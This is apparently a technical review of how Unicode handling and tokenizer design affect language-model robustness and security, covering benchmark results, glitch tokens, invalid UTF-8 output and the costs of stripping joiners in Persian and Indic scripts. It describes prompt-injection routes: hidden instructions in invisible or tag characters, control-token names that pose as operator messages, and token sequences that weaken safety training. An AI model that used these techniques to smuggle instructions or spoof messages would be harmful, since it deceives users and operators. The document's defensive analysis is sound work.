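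Invisible characters hardly affected accuracy in Chinese but reduced it by a quarter in Farsi. Farsi spelling uses an invisible character to control how letters join, so a misplaced one can disrupt both the letters and the word boundaries. Processing bytes did not protect against this, since the model with ByT5's tokenizer lost 32%.

Other changes also affected some languages more than others. Typing noise, such as typos and missing spaces, reduced performance by 15% in English and 21% in the other languages. Adding Farsi's optional vowel marks reduced it by 41%, and writing Chinese in Latin letters reduced it by 60%, although both are legitimate ways to write.

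### Why Unicode styling defeated nearly every tokenizer

Unicode styling caused the largest average loss, and only the model with XGLM's tokenizer avoided most of it. Putting letters in circles or brackets reduced accuracy by 67% on average, to about 31%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the small differences between the other tokenizers are weak evidence of which one is better.

Styling usually changes every letter of a word, so the styled word shares no tokens with the original. Working with bytes doesn't solve this, because the bytes of a double-struck P have no useful resemblance to the byte of an ordinary P. A model can learn that they represent the same letter only from examples, which are rare in ordinary training text.

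Rare characters are only part of the explanation. Putting ordinary hyphens between the letters of each word lowered performance by 67%, and putting spaces there lowered it by 64%. The model with ByT5's tokenizer lost about as much as the others. Hyphens and spaces are common characters, so the problem was apparently that the models had not learned to recognize words written this way.

XGLM's advantage disappeared for styles that NFKC cannot undo. Its model lost 87% on upside-down text, the most of any model, compared with an average of 60%. Even where NFKC applies, it can add extra characters. It turns a single character for a letter in brackets into three, which may be why XGLM's model still lost 19% on enclosed letters.

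### Why ByT5 and TokenMonster held up better

The model with ByT5's tokenizer did well on spelling errors because a small change to a word makes only a small change to its bytes. If "doctor" is misspelled as "doctro", ByT5's tokenizer produces the same six bytes with two of them swapped. Llama's tokenizer has a single token for "doctor" but splits the misspelling into "do", "ct" and "ro", which have little connection to the word's meaning.

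*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) measured this effect in five families of tokenizers. When a tenth of the characters were replaced at random, each replacement changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a whole word changed only 1.0 to 1.7.

TokenMonster had the smallest average loss, even though its vocabulary is small and comes entirely from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest this is because it represents words more consistently, though they call the explanation speculative. Many tokenizers have different tokens for "hello" with and without a capital or a space before it, so the model has to learn separately that they mean the same thing. TokenMonster looks ahead before it divides the text and uses fewer variants of each word. For Farsi, a simpler explanation may be that TokenMonster behaves almost like a byte-level tokenizer.

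However, a model with a smaller relative loss can still answer fewer questions correctly. TokenMonster's model had the lowest accuracy on unaltered questions, 76% across all languages and subjects, compared with 80% for ByT5's and 87% for Llama's. After the average loss, all three score roughly 62% to 64%. On English questions with look-alike letters, TokenMonster's model was right about 80% of the time and Llama's about 88%.

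The same problem appears in another of the study's experiments, which used a method that calculates the probability of each byte from a model trained on tokens. The method reduced the average accuracy loss on altered questions from 26% to 17% for the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer, but accuracy on unaltered questions fell from 86% to 65%. The converted model was therefore less accurate on both altered and unaltered questions.

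Chance also accounts for some of the ranking. Across three training runs from different starting values, the average loss of the model with Llama's tokenizer ranged from 24% to 27%. All the tokenizers except TokenMonster (17%) fall between 22% and 27%, so their exact order within that range means little.

ByT5's tokenizer also needs far more tokens than the others, at 4.40 per English word compared with 1.14 to 1.75. A model that uses it can therefore process much less text at once within a fixed token limit.

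### Whether a larger model removes the problem

To test the effect of size, the researchers trained models with Llama's tokenizer at three scales.

| Loss | 300 million parameters | 1 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing noise, English | 20% | 15% | 9% |
| Typing noise, other languages | 26% | 24% | 14% |
| Unicode styling, English | 57% | 59% | 60% |
| All changes | 26% | 26% | 22% |

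The largest model lost about half as much to typing noise as the smallest, but size did not help with Unicode styling. All three models use the same tokenizer, so the experiment can't show whether the differences between tokenizers shrink as models grow.

Altıntaş and colleagues also tested 20 multilingual models from other organizations, many larger and trained on far more data. The average loss for these models was 16%, compared with 24% for their own. They describe the improvement as modest and conclude that tokenizer design matters more than size or training.

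That conclusion seems too strong. The TokSuite model with Qwen 3's tokenizer lost 16% to English typing noise and 57% to Unicode styling. Alibaba's own Qwen3-8B, which uses the same tokenizer, lost nothing to typing noise and 30% to styling. The two models differ in size, training data and training methods, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause, but it shows that a model can improve greatly without a new tokenizer. Today's leading models are much larger and have probably improved further.

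### Ordinary variation and deliberate attacks

TokSuite measures how models handle text variations that ordinary users might produce. An attacker can instead search for the most damaging alteration, as Boucher and colleagues did. The average losses in TokSuite may therefore be much lower than those from a deliberate attack.

The models also had no training in following instructions, and they didn't write answers. The test counted whichever of the given options a model gave the highest probability as its answer. It therefore can't show whether a tokenizer makes a chatbot more likely to follow a hidden instruction or to answer a harmful request written in disguised letters.

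It also cannot isolate the effect of one tokenizer feature, because existing tokenizers differ in several at once. NFKC's effect on styled letters is an exception, because it follows directly from what the normalization does.

### Newer models that work with bytes

Other studies give mixed results on whether processing smaller units makes a model more robust. Tao and colleagues trained four models in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are. When a tenth of the characters were replaced at random, the character-level model kept 70% of its performance, while the three with larger tokens kept 49% to 55%. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) also found byte-level models more robust than a token-based one given the same training data and computation.

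*Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (Bao, Leng and colleagues, 2026) converted existing models to byte-level ones instead of training new ones. It tested both versions on altered text, such as text with missing or repeated letters, and measured how much of their above-chance accuracy they kept. The original Llama model kept 59.7% and its fully byte-level version kept 55.4%. For Qwen, the figure fell from 68.3% to 53.4%.

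Many byte-level models save computation by grouping bytes into chunks, and they learn where to divide the text. Bao and colleagues found that their models nearly always ended a chunk just before a space. Putting a space after every letter therefore makes each letter a separate chunk. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* that byte-level methods move the design of the tokenizer elsewhere rather than remove the need for it.

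Results from the released models in the TokSuite study fit this argument. Bolmo-1B, which groups bytes in this way, lost 23% under English typing noise, more than any of the fourteen TokSuite models. ByT5's tokenizer has no learned boundaries that an alteration could disturb.

Training on altered text helped Bao and colleagues' models more than switching to byte input did. The training raised the original Llama model's score from 59.7% to 68.7% and the byte-input version's from 59.1% to 69.9%. Byte input made a clear difference for words with spaces between the letters, where training left the original model's accuracy at 46.6% but raised the byte-input version's from 48.8% to 56.1%.

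### How far a tokenizer can serve as a defense

Built-in NFKC is the only feature in TokSuite with a large and well-explained protective effect, and it works mainly on styled letters. It protects every application that uses the model, including those whose developers have not considered Unicode. However, it applies to all text, including superscripts and other styling that carries meaning. A developer who instead applies NFKC before the tokenizer gets the same protection but can exempt mathematics and keep the original text.

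Built-in normalization also leaves open most opportunities for hidden changes. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) measured how much hidden information text in 40 languages could carry through look-alike and invisible characters. On average, 99% of this capacity remained after NFC, 83% after NFKC and 68% after conversion with the Unicode Consortium's confusables table.

An "unknown" token could stop messages written in tag characters. If the vocabulary contains none of these characters, the tokenizer turns them all into the same token, and the message is lost. Byte fallback keeps the characters distinct, so a capable model might still read the message. But the "unknown" token would also erase rare names, emoji and some correctly spelled words, so a filter that deletes only tag characters is a better defense.

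*BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) presents a tokenizer for Indian languages that doesn't detect or remove zero-width spaces or right-to-left overrides, and explicitly leaves that task to the application. This is a sensible division because a tokenizer doesn't report what it removed. A tokenizer is also difficult to change after the model has been trained on its particular tokens, while a developer can update a separate filter at any time.

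The tokenizer still matters when a developer switches models. A filter written for XGLM might never have needed to handle styled letters, because XGLM's tokenizer applies NFKC. A new model without NFKC would receive those letters unchanged.

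## Weaknesses below the level of characters

Unicode's standards govern characters and the bytes that encode them, but not the tokens a language model receives. Most current tokenizers can build tokens from bytes, so a token may hold only part of a character. A prompt made of harmless characters can therefore reach the model in an unusual form, and a model can produce output that isn't valid text.

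### When UTF-8 had several forms of one character

UTF-8 once had a similar weakness. Its bit patterns leave room for leading zeros, so a program could store a one-byte character in two or three bytes, much as 007 means 7. Version 3.0 of the Unicode Standard barred programs from producing these "overlong" forms but allowed them to interpret any they received.

Overlong forms let text get past filters, as the Unicode Consortium's *Corrigendum #1* (2000) explains. One program checks the bytes for dangerous characters but doesn't recognize overlong forms. A second program accepts those forms when it converts the bytes into characters, and so produces characters that the first should have removed. The Unicode Consortium later gave the example of the backslash, which can give access to other folders on a server.

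In October 2000 such a flaw came to light in IIS, Microsoft's web server. *Security concerns with UTF-8* (Hart, 2000) reports that the whole IIS team worked on it through a Friday night and that Microsoft called major customers at home that weekend. Hart also reproduces a message from a security professional who had found no decoder in their tests that heeded an earlier standard's warning about overlong forms.

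Members of Unicode's technical committee disagreed about the remedy. Ken Whistler wanted only to recommend that security-conscious programs detect overlong forms, since a strict rule might make even a simple text-copying function violate the standard. Mark Davis saw three possible fixes: add more filtering, have the converter reject overlong forms, or make the first filter handle UTF-8. Davis thought fixing the converter would often be easiest. On November 9, 2000, the committee required converters to reject overlong forms, so every character now has exactly one valid UTF-8 form.

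*Unicode 3.1 and contradictions* (Kuhn, 2001) described the general problem as checking text in one representation and interpreting it in another. Language-model systems normally work this way, because filters check characters and the model processes tokens. They can't simply copy the remedy of 2000, which banned overlong UTF-8 forms that nobody needed, because a tokenizer needs its short tokens to spell rare words.

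### One word, many token sequences

Sawada and Goyal (2025), in *Train It and Forget It*, use the word "quantize" to show how the same vocabulary can divide a word in several ways:

| Method | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Standard byte-pair encoding | qu, an, tize |
| Longest possible token first | quanti, z, e |
| Fewest tokens | quant, ize |
| One letter at a time | q, u, a, n, t, i, z, e |

A vocabulary with only the pieces in this table would allow 15 sequences. The tokenizer normally produces just the first, because it joins pieces in the order it learned to join them. Once it has joined "a" with "n" and "t" with "ize", it can no longer form "quant".

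All 15 sequences turn back into the same eight letters, so a filter that reads text can't tell them apart, but the model starts from different vectors for each. Sawada and Goyal measured the effect by dividing the prompts for Qwen2-7B-Instruct in unusual ways without retraining the model:

| Division of the prompt | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Czech-to-English translation | Resemblance of continuations to human writing |
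|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65.6% | 0.685 | 0.904 |
| One letter at a time | 62.4% | 0.520 | 0.399 |
| Pieces joined in random order | 61.7% | 0.633 | 0.245 |

Higher scores are better in every column. The model still understood most of the questions, but its open-ended writing became much worse. The two compact methods, longest token first and fewest tokens, had little effect.

*UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare et al., 2025) cites research in which unusual token sequences weakened a model's safety training. It also describes the main defense, in which a provider accepts only text from outside and runs the tokenizer itself. No experiment is needed to show that this works against sequences an outsider chooses directly, because a standard tokenizer always gives the same tokens for the same text. An application that must accept token numbers can convert them to text and tokenize it again.

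Accepting only text also keeps out tokens that ordinary text never produces. For example, a vocabulary with byte fallback includes byte tokens for plain English letters, which go unused because those letters already have their own tokens. Researchers have found that some of these unused tokens cause erratic behavior.

A user can still change the tokens by changing the characters, for instance with look-alike letters, so the application still needs its character filters. The defense also does not help with models whose weights anyone can download, since whoever runs such a model also controls its tokenizer.

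Applications can also create unusual token sequences by accident. Firestone and colleagues prove that tokenizing two pieces of text separately and joining the results can give different tokens from tokenizing the whole text. For example, a program that receives "quant" and "ize" separately may pass the model those two tokens instead of the usual three. Joining the text before tokenizing it is safer.

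### Control tokens in user text

Chat systems use control tokens to mark where each message begins and who wrote it. Each control token has its own entry in the vocabulary and a written name that developers use in templates. If the tokenizer converts that name into the control token wherever it appears, a user's message or a web page that contains the name could seem to begin a new message from the operator.

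The defense is to tokenize outside text with control-token recognition turned off. A control token's written name then becomes ordinary tokens for letters and punctuation, and only the application can insert the real control token. This separation follows from how the tokenizer works, and a developer can test it by submitting every control token's name as user text and checking that none of the control-token IDs appears in the tokenized result. It doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore text that merely looks like the start of a new message.

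Searching the text for the names and deleting them protects less well than switching off recognition, because a later cleaning step can reassemble a name, just as it can reassemble a word that a mail filter would have caught. With recognition off, a reassembled name would still be ordinary text.

*BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, the tokenizer for Indian languages, leaves the filtering of invisible characters to the application. In an audit, its developer placed such characters next to chat template markers, and neither this tokenizer nor any other byte-level tokenizer tested removed them. The application should therefore filter each message before adding the markers, while it can still distinguish outside text from its own.

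### Tokens that seldom occur in training

A model learns the vector for each token from the training texts that contain it. If a token is rare in those texts, its vector receives few updates, and the model may behave unpredictably when the token appears in a prompt. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a single token in some GPT models that triggered erratic behavior. Alqahtani and colleagues attribute this behavior to skewed training data. The problem can arise when a developer builds the vocabulary from one collection of text and trains the model on another, where some of the strings are much rarer.

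Byte-pair encoding also creates rare tokens by design. It may first build the token "includ" because that sequence is frequent, and later build "include", "including" and "includes" from it. After that, "includ" rarely appears alone, but it stays in the vocabulary.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, looked for such leftovers in a large collection of English web pages. For each token they calculated

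R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂),

where F₁ is how often the token remains in the finished text and F₂ is how often a longer token absorbs it. A low R suggests a leftover. They then kept tokens with varied neighbors, because a prefix such as "re" is useful in many words, while "includ" has only a few possible endings.

| Tokenizer | English entries | Leftovers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 150,426 | 15,584 | 10.4% |
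| Llama 3 | 98,102 | 7,966 | 8.1% |
| OpenAI's o200k_base | 128,856 | 10,337 | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72,281 | 4,686 | 6.5% |
| Qwen | 94,376 | 4,784 | 5.1% |
| BLOOM | 107,963 | 4,394 | 4.1% |

The first three tokenizers use a different version of byte-pair encoding and needed different thresholds, so their shares aren't directly comparable with the others. These tokens can appear without an attack. A doubled letter or a stray full stop in "assembly" can produce the rare token "sembly".

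LiteToken removes the leftover tokens without retraining the model. It runs the original tokenizer, splits any leftover into smaller pieces, and then rejoins the pieces without forming leftovers. For example, "corruptions" changes from "cor" and "ruptions" to "corruption" and "s". LiteToken also prevents the model from producing the removed tokens.

To test this, Sun and colleagues altered 10,000 questions so that each contained a leftover. The alterations lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.78 points with the original tokenizer and by 0.82 points with LiteToken. For Qwen3-32B, the losses were 0.98 and 0.29 points, respectively.

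Much of this improvement comes from lower scores on the unaltered questions. On altered questions, LiteToken raised the larger model's score only from 83.12 to 83.30, while its score on unaltered questions apparently fell by about half a point. The smaller model gained half a point on altered questions and lost about as much on unaltered ones. On standard benchmarks, the losses were mostly a few tenths of a point or less. LiteToken can thus clean up a vocabulary with little loss in performance, but the evidence that it improves security is weak.

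It would also miss many tokens like "SolidGoldMagikarp". When a string isn't part of any longer token, F₂ is zero and R is 1, however rare the string is. To find these tokens, developers have to count how often each one occurs in the model's own training data or examine the learned vectors. Alqahtani and colleagues recommend both as standard checks, and developers can run many such audits on existing models without retraining them.

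A developer who is about to train a model can also reuse the slots of rare tokens. In BrahmicTokenizer, pieces of Indian-language text replace 2,372 entries, nearly all of which never occurred in a test collection of about a billion tokens. A model trained with the new vocabulary would have many more examples from which to learn the vectors for those slots. The report on the tokenizer includes no such model, so it provides no evidence about how one would behave.

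### Invisible characters inherited from web pages

BrahmicTokenizer's audit also searched for odd entries in the vocabulary itself. It found 46 among 131,072:

| Contents of the entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Replacement characters left over from broken UTF-8 | 20 |
| Zero-width characters or bidirectional controls | 18 |
| Code points that Unicode reserves for private use | 4 |
| Fragments of HTML codes | 4 |

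All four kinds of entry came from OpenAI's o200k_base tokenizer, which the developer had adapted. Byte-pair encoding selects strings by frequency, so an invisible character that occurs often enough in web pages can get its own entry or become part of a longer one.

The developer kept the entries because they still occurred in the test collection and because deleting them might have disabled other tokens. Sawada and Goyal give the example of a tokenizer that builds "ant" by adding "t" to "an". If someone deletes "an", the tokenizer can no longer produce "ant". LiteToken avoids this problem by splitting the unwanted tokens after the original tokenizer has finished, but ordinary tokenizer software doesn't have this extra step.

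Such entries also persist because a vocabulary is hard to change after training. New projects often adopt an existing tokenizer to save work and stay compatible with other software, and they inherit these entries with it.

The 18 entries are not very dangerous in themselves. A byte-level tokenizer can represent every invisible character without them, and a dedicated token may help a model learn to handle one, as Boucher and colleagues suggested in 2021. An application that already removes unwanted invisible characters from input and output needs no extra filter for these entries.

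### Tokens that hold part of a character

A byte-level tokenizer can split any non-ASCII character across tokens. The mathematical sign ∀ ("for all") is three bytes in UTF-8, E2 88 80. A tokenizer might put the first two bytes in one token and the last in another, and neither token is valid UTF-8 alone.

Firestone and colleagues prove that any vocabulary containing a token that is not valid UTF-8 can produce invalid text. The vocabulary can form a sequence from that token alone, and that sequence is not valid UTF-8.

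The proof covers nearly every current tokenizer design. Byte-level tokenizers, such as those of OpenAI, Qwen and Llama 3, can put any bytes in a token. Tokenizers with byte fallback, such as Mistral's and Gemma's, normally use whole characters but also have a separate token for each byte, and half of these bytes are not valid UTF-8 on their own. More training can make invalid output rarer but does not rule it out.

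A second result is that software can corrupt a character if it converts tokens to text as they arrive, as chatbots do when they display an answer word by word. The two tokens of ∀ give the right sign when converted together, but converting them one at a time gives two errors, which most programs display as the replacement character (U+FFFD). Joining the converted pieces afterwards doesn't restore the sign, because the original bytes are gone.

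This caused bugs in software for running language models. In 2023 a user reported garbled text from Hugging Face's software, and similar programs, including vLLM and SGLang, had the same problem. The usual fix is to hold tokens back until they form a complete character, then display it. Some languages expose the bug more than others, so a developer who tested only with English might never notice it. In an example from Firestone and colleagues, OpenAI's cl100k_base tokenizer splits several letters in the first word of the Rigveda, a Sanskrit text, while Qwen3's tokenizer splits none in two words of Serbian.

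A safety filter that reads streamed output in separate pieces can make the same error and check different text from what the user receives. It should check the accumulated output instead.

Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, measured how well models produce valid UTF-8. They trained a small model on English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean text. Its general ability to predict text stopped improving much after 2.1 billion tokens, but its ability to complete unfinished characters without context took 4.2 billion. They also gave ten released models prompts that ended partway through a character:

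| Model | Output entirely valid | Score with credit for unfinished characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 89.8% | 99.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.9% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.0% | 97.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9% | 33.6% |

These results don't show how often a chatbot produces invalid text. Prompts seldom end mid-character, and the test checked the output after only five steps, when many models had probably not yet finished the last character. The high scores in the right-hand column support this explanation for every model in the table except the small Gemma model.

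### Constrained decoding and its limits

Constrained decoding can prevent invalid output. After each token, a program works out which bytes may come next and blocks every token that would break the rules of UTF-8. If it also stops the model from ending its answer in the middle of a character, the output is always valid.

Valid output may still contain the wrong character. In tests where the context indicated a particular character, Qwen-3.5 9B usually produced valid output but completed the right character only 0.5% of the time. Moon and colleagues suggest that models with large vocabularies get little training in spelling characters in bytes, because most characters have their own tokens. Their small model, which had a much smaller vocabulary, completed the right character 60.3% of the time.

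Constrained decoding can also fail if it works with characters instead of bytes. SynCode, which makes a model's output follow a given grammar, originally checked characters. When Firestone and colleagues used it to request a single emoji in response to each of 100 tweets, SynCode crashed every time. After they changed it to check bytes, it never crashed, and the model chose the expected emoji in 62% of cases.

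Many applications use models without constrained decoding, so the software that receives the output has to handle invalid bytes safely. The Unicode Consortium advises programs to stop with an error or insert the replacement character, and never to delete the bytes silently, since deletion joins the text on either side and may create a dangerous word. A decoder must also not discard a valid character that follows a broken one. If it discards the quotation mark that ends a string, the program may treat the text after it as part of the string. Firestone and colleagues consider the warning against silent deletion particularly relevant to software that runs model-written code.

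## Characters that cannot simply be removed

A filter that deletes every invisible character is simple to write and works well against hidden messages, but it damages ordinary text in several languages. The damage comes mainly from deleting the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C), which prevents neighboring letters from joining, and the zero-width joiner (U+200D), which signals that the font should use a joined form.

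### Words that depend on an invisible character

Persian uses the Arabic script, in which most letters connect to their neighbors. Writers put a non-joiner inside a word to break the connection, often between a stem and an ending. In the Unicode Consortium's example, the letters noon, alef, meem, heh, alef and yeh mean "names of" without a non-joiner, but "a letter" (correspondence) with one after the heh. The table adds the Consortium's examples from Malayalam and Sinhala, and a second Persian example from its standard for source code.

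| Language | Word | Invisible character | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | "a letter" | Non-joiner | "names of" |
| Persian | "update" | Non-joiner | The name Behrooz |
| Malayalam | "eyewitness" | Non-joiner | A misspelling |
| Sinhala | "Sri Lanka" | Joiner | "Sri" has an unacceptable shape |

The Malayalam and Sinhala words both contain a virama, a sign that removes the vowel a consonant otherwise carries. Fonts often merge the consonant before a virama with the one after it. The non-joiner prevents this in the Malayalam word, and the joiner is used to produce it in the Sinhala word. In "Sri Lanka", the invisible joiner matters more than the ordinary space, which a writer can leave out without making the name illegible.

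The zero-width non-joiner is common in Persian. For *H-Net++*, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2025) collected 2.32 million Persian documents to train language models, and 89.2% of them contained a non-joiner. About 45% of the non-joiners were in compound words, 29% in verb forms such as *mi-ravam* ("I go"), and 15% in plurals. The collection is weighted toward formal writing, and non-joiners were much rarer in its tweets.

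Doostmohammadi, Nassajian and Rahimi observe in *Joint Persian Word Segmentation Correction and Zero-Width Non-Joiner Recognition Using BERT* (2020) that few people follow the official rules for the non-joiner, even in formal Persian. Some type a space instead, and others run the parts of the word together. Persian readers are therefore used to missing non-joiners, which limits the harm from deleting them. But a filter that treated every non-joiner as a sign of an attack would flag most formal Persian documents.

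### Where identifiers may contain joiners

The same characters make names easier to spoof, because in most positions they have no visible effect. A 2007 Unicode Consortium proposal aimed to allow the joiners where normal text requires them, exclude as many cases as possible where they make no visible difference, and keep the rules simple enough for programmers to implement.

Since version 15.0 of Unicode, the general security profile for identifiers has excluded both joiners by default. A system that needs them can declare an exception, but should then accept them in only three contexts:

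- **A non-joiner between connecting letters.** The letter before it must be able to connect to the next one, and the letter after it must be able to connect back. This covers "a letter" in Persian.
- **A non-joiner after a virama.** There must be a letter before the virama and another after the non-joiner, as in the Malayalam word.
- **A joiner after a virama.** There must be a letter before the virama, and the character after the joiner must not be a vowel sign that attaches to a consonant. This covers "Sri".

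The rules also allow certain accents and other marks at some points in these sequences. A 2023 Unicode Consortium draft further requires each sequence to stay within one script and be in NFC.

The Consortium acknowledges that these rules "greatly limit visual confusability" but do not prevent it. Tamil, for example, needs a joining character in only one case. The rules permit many others, and most of the resulting Tamil sequences look the same as they would without the character. A system for Tamil names can allow that case and reject the rest. In some scripts a joiner *before* a virama also changes the appearance, and the Consortium has not settled whether identifiers need that distinction.

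Comparing skeletons catches the Tamil duplicates because the procedure deletes both joiners. This deletion also gives "a letter" and "names of" the same skeleton, although they look different. A site that compared usernames this way would refuse whichever was registered second, a minor inconvenience for one user, but the same deletion in a document would change what the writer said.

Unicode used to recommend allowing joiners in identifiers only with extra checks, which led some programming languages to exclude them (Leroy and Davis, 2022, *Proposed changes to Unicode properties and reports for source code handling*). Rust and Python excluded joiners but accepted 256 variation selectors, which are also invisible and rarely have any visible effect. Excluding joiners prevented programmers who write in Persian from spelling words correctly and added little security. Leroy and Davis proposed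 adding joiners to the basic definition of an identifier, which is separate from the security profile.

A participant in a C++ discussion was later surprised that programming languages had to opt out of the joiner instead of opting in. In *Re: UAX Profiles*, Leroy (2024) replied that modern human languages need the joiners and that the variation selectors already posed the same security problem. The Unicode Consortium now advises tools that check source code to permit the joiners in the three contexts. The check also helps honest programmers, since someone with a Persian keyboard can accidentally type a non-joiner where it has no effect and get a confusing error from code that looks correct.

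### Emoji, mathematics and right-to-left text

The three context rules cover only letters, so a filter that used them alone would break many emoji. One of Di Cristofaro's examples, an emoji of two women kissing, consists of eight code points: a woman, a heart, a kiss mark and a second woman, plus three joiners and a variation selector. Without the joiners, the reader sees four separate pictures. Software that doesn't support the combined image shows the same four, so readers can usually still understand the meaning.

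NFKC can do more serious damage to mathematics because it strips the formatting from superscripts and styled letters. Three of the notations in this table come from Leroy and Davis, who wanted to allow them in identifiers, and the last comes from the Consortium's source-code standard.

| Original | After NFKC | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| f⁽⁴⁾ | f(4) | The fourth derivative becomes the function's value at 4 |
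| xₖ₊₁ | xk+1 | The next term of a sequence becomes a product plus 1 |
| Ca²⁺ | Ca2+ | The charge on a calcium ion becomes a count of atoms |
| 𝒓 and r | r and r | A vector and its length get the same name |

The conversion in the last row causes an error in Python, which applies NFKC to variable names. In the Consortium's example, a function that computes gravitational acceleration stores a position as 𝒓 and its length as r. Python treats them as one variable, so the length replaces the position and the function returns a single number instead of a vector. A model that received a physics problem after NFKC would have to guess from context which quantity each r meant.

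Right-to-left text sometimes needs bidirectional controls to display correctly. The Consortium gives the example of an Arabic sentence that means "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google", with both company names in Latin letters. In a left-to-right paragraph, YouTube appears on the left and Google on the right, so an Arabic reader, reading from the right, sees that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube. Two invisible controls, one at each end of the sentence, fix the order.

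Deleting those controls from a prompt would not mislead the model, but deleting them from its answer could reverse the sentence for the reader. A developer who uses the same function to clean input and output might never notice the problem, because the stored text would still be correct.

### What cleaning has done to corpora and models

*Beyond Vanilla Fine-Tuning* (2025), a study of translation for Sri Lankan languages, reports that SentencePiece, a widely used program for building tokenizers, replaced the joiner with a space. Models that used it produced wrong text in languages such as Sinhala, Kannada and Malayalam. The researchers' correction became part of SentencePiece, but it could not help models already trained on the damaged text, so they added a step after translation that puts a joiner back wherever a virama comes before either of two Sinhala letters.

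This repair works because the missing joiner is fairly predictable in those positions, such as the one in "Sri". The same approach would fail for the Persian example, because both spellings are real words. The case is also relevant to Graves's view that filtering in the tokenizer would be the most robust defense against hidden instructions, because an application developer cannot restore characters that the tokenizer deletes.

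The effect on accuracy is harder to establish. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama corrupted the non-joiners in Persian text and found that models with ordinary tokenizers failed badly once the corruption passed 20%. On their overall measure of robustness to spelling noise, these models scored 45% to 52%, while models that read bytes scored 59% to 69%. In the TokSuite tests, however, invisible characters in Farsi hurt the byte-level model more than average. The two studies trained different models and altered the text differently, so their results don't establish whether reading bytes helps.

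Random corruption is also harsher than consistent removal, because it makes the same word appear in several forms. Removal sometimes helps. *A Comprehensive Approach to Misspelling Correction with BERT and Levenshtein Distance* (2024) compared two versions of ParsBERT, a Persian language model. Replacing the non-joiners noticeably improved the older version, which had not learned to handle them, but made no difference to the newer one, so the best treatment depends on what the model learned in training. None of these experiments used a current large model, which would probably recover more from context.

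Some normalization is useful whether or not the joiners are kept. Persian text often mixes the Persian and Arabic forms of the letters kaf and yeh, which have different code points. *Graphemic Normalization of the Perso-Arabic Script* (2022) set out to test whether merging such variants helps models predict text and translate. According to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026), a review, studies of this kind show that merging can improve both. This kind of cleaning follows the spelling of one language, unlike a rule that deletes a whole class of characters from every language.

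Recent projects also choose rules by language:

- *HelaBERT* (2026), a Sinhala model, removed other invisible characters from its training text but kept both joiners.
- *L3Cube-MahaPOS* (2026), a Marathi dataset, kept joiners that change a word's appearance and dropped redundant ones.
- *grapheme-kit* (2026), a set of text-processing tools, removes both joiners from Tamil, presumably including the one case where Tamil needs them.
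- *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a Tamil model, removed joiners that followed a virama, and removed every joiner from one of its text sources, Project Madurai.

*Agaram 2.5B* also provides the clearest measurement of harm, though it concerns ordinary spaces. The developers first built its English, mathematics and code collections with a rule that shortened every run of four or more spaces. The rule was not aimed at code and seemed harmless for prose, but Python uses spaces at the start of a line to show which commands belong together. Only 106 of 500 sampled Python files were still valid. After the developers rebuilt the collections with the spaces intact, 452 were.

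### Four ways to handle these characters

A model system can remove all invisible characters, remove only those in unexpected places, mark them for a person to see, or pass them through and keep a record. These options differ in whom mistakes harm.

| Option | Who bears the cost | Where it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Remove everything | Users of languages that need joiners, and emoji users | Tool names, commands and other fields limited to ASCII; a classifier's own copy |
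| Remove by context | Developers, and users with unusual but legitimate spellings | General chat, web pages and documents |
| Mark visibly | The person who has to interpret the marks | Code review and approval windows |
| Pass through and log | The operator, and anyone harmed if the model follows hidden text | Translation or research by a model that cannot act |

Removing characters by context requires the three rules for letters, an exact list of emoji sequences, and exceptions for mathematics if the filter also applies NFKC. Developers have to update these rules, lists and exceptions as Unicode changes. The rules will still delete some characters that writers included on purpose. They allow for newspapers, street signs and company names, but not for a textbook that shows how a letter looks when joined to nothing. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama also mention that Persian poets use non-joiners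 in unconventional ways to fit the meter.

Visible marks must not change the text they explain, and inserting a symbol between two Persian letters could alter their shapes. The Unicode Consortium therefore suggests drawing a thin vertical bar over the text for a non-joiner, the same bar topped with a small x for a joiner, and preferably no mark where the character has its expected effect. Microsoft's Notepad uses these marks. They help only human readers, so a model would need a note listing the characters and their positions. The note would have to be separate from the text because writing a code such as "U+200C" into the middle of a word would split it into unfamiliar tokens.

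Logging causes users no trouble at first, but it protects nobody until someone reads the log. A translation service can accept this delay because the worst result is usually a bad translation. If an agent can send email, an investigator might find the hidden instruction only after the agent has followed it.

### Strict removal when the stakes are high

Strict removal is easiest to defend for an agent that reads messages from strangers and can move money or forward private files. Deleting a joiner usually leaves a misspelling that Persian readers already know from informal writing, while a hidden instruction that gets through the filter could cause an irreversible loss. Developers are also less likely to make mistakes with a short deletion rule than with a set of context rules and exceptions. If the system keeps the original message, it can still show the user the correct spelling.

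Removing these characters can change a word, which can matter most in high-stakes settings such as medicine, law and finance, and the errors would fall on the same language communities every time. Names are a particular problem because removing a character can turn one name into another. An agent that deletes the zero-width non-joiner from a file name meaning "update" in Persian would look for a file called "Behrooz" instead, and might find the wrong file.

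Context rules provide much of the protection that removing every joining character would. Each of the three rules requires a letter or virama before the joining character, with at most a few marks in between, so a second joining character directly after the first always fails. A filter based on these rules would therefore break up the long runs in which researchers have hidden instructions, while keeping the single non-joiner in a Persian word. The filter would also have to delete tag characters and stray variation selectors, which the rules do not cover.

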